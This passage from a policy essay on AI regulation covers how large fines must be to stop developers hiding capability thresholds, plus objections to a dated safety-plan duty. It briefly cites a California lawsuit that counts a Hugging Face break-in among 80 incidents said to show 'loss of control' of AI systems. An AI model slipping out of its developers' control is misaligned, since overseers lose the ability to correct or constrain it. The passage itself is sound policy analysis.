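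The EU's revised due diligence directive caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover. Companies must comply from July 2029, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons (2025). Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that US Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed an AI Safety Board and penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. For a developer with a turnover of $40 billion, the EU cap would be $1.2 billion, and a single violation would have to last more than 13 years to cost as much at the Senate bill's maximum daily penalty.

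Whether a fine deters a company from hiding a threshold depends on what a hold would cost. Let *H* be that cost, *F* the fine and *d* the chance that the regulator finds out. A company that declares the threshold pays *H*. One that hides it pays *H* + *F* if the regulator finds out and nothing otherwise. Declaring is cheaper if:

*F* > *H* × (1 − *d*) ÷ *d*

If the regulator discovers one in four hidden thresholds, the fine must be more than three times the cost of the hold to deter concealment. Suppose a month's hold costs $600 million for the developer with a $40 billion turnover. The maximum fine of $1.2 billion is then enough if the regulator catches more than a third of violators. If a year's hold costs $7.2 billion, the regulator would have to catch about 86% of them.

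A cap of 3% is therefore too low to enforce a long hold without excellent detection. A legislature could raise the cap, or tie the fine to what the company gained by continuing. It should also let the regulator bar the model from the market and hold executives personally responsible for false records. Fines for declaring a threshold late should be much smaller than fines for concealing it, so that a company that has missed the deadline still has a reason to declare it.

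Lawsuits are a poor substitute for a plan duty because they usually follow an incident. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. A court may eventually decide what OpenAI should have done, and a plan duty would give it a written standard for the next case.

### Objections to a combined duty

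A law written now may freeze tests and thresholds that will soon be outdated, so the clauses put the duties in the Act but leave thresholds and growth rates to the regulator, who can change them at short notice. Lehane similarly writes that common state rules should not mean "freezing requirements in place". But companies will then lobby the regulator at every revision. Publishing the reasons for each change makes that lobbying easier to detect but won't prevent it.

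Companies might also use an approved plan as a defence against lawsuits. A developer whose model causes a disaster could argue that it met every date and that the regulator had accepted its thresholds. The Act should state that compliance is not a defence to a claim for damages, in line with Amodei's view that safety rules should supplement ordinary liability. A court could still treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, which would give companies more reason to go beyond what is needed to avoid the fine.

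OpenAI and Anthropic keep separate compliance documents, which could make the shield more useful if the companies promise less in them than in their own policies. A legislature would do better to require each company to list and explain the differences between its compliance document and its policy than to make every voluntary promise enforceable, which would lead companies to stop making such promises.

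Secrecy is a stronger argument against publishing the whole plan than against having one. Some details, such as unfinished security work and exact test questions, need to stay private. The regulator and the evaluator should see the full plan, while the public version should give the dates, thresholds, results and changes. Anthropic already commits to disclosing each redaction in its Risk Reports and to trying to justify it briefly. Under a plan duty, the evaluator should also confirm that no redaction hides a missed target or an active hold.

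Competition from developers the law doesn't cover is harder to answer. InfoCom notes that President Trump has cited the risk of China catching up as an argument for lighter rules. A legislature can cover every company that offers a model in its market, wherever that company trains it, but it can't stop a foreign developer that stays away. The dated duties make long holds less likely, unless nobody knows how to build the safeguard. In that case, domestic developers may lose their lead because of the law. A legislature that still keeps the hold is deciding that the lead is worth less than the risk, and it should say so openly. Lehane accepts that compatible international standards will be necessary.

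The last objection is that a dated plan treats further scaling as settled. In its plan, Larkfield gives the date by which it could have a model that automates AI research, and a reader may take this as a schedule for building one. Unlike an emissions pathway, the plan leads towards more of what causes the danger. People who want to ban such models have good reason to worry that a regulator who approves the dates will come to treat building the models as approved too.

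The Act should therefore state that a date does not permit a company to develop anything, and that the legislature may prohibit a capability whatever safeguards a company has. The Act could also require the developer to explain, before approaching each threshold, why the benefits of going further justify the risks. Anthropic already promises to explain this in its Risk Reports for models it has built. Under a plan duty, the explanation would be due at the early-warning threshold, while the company can still decide not to build the next model.
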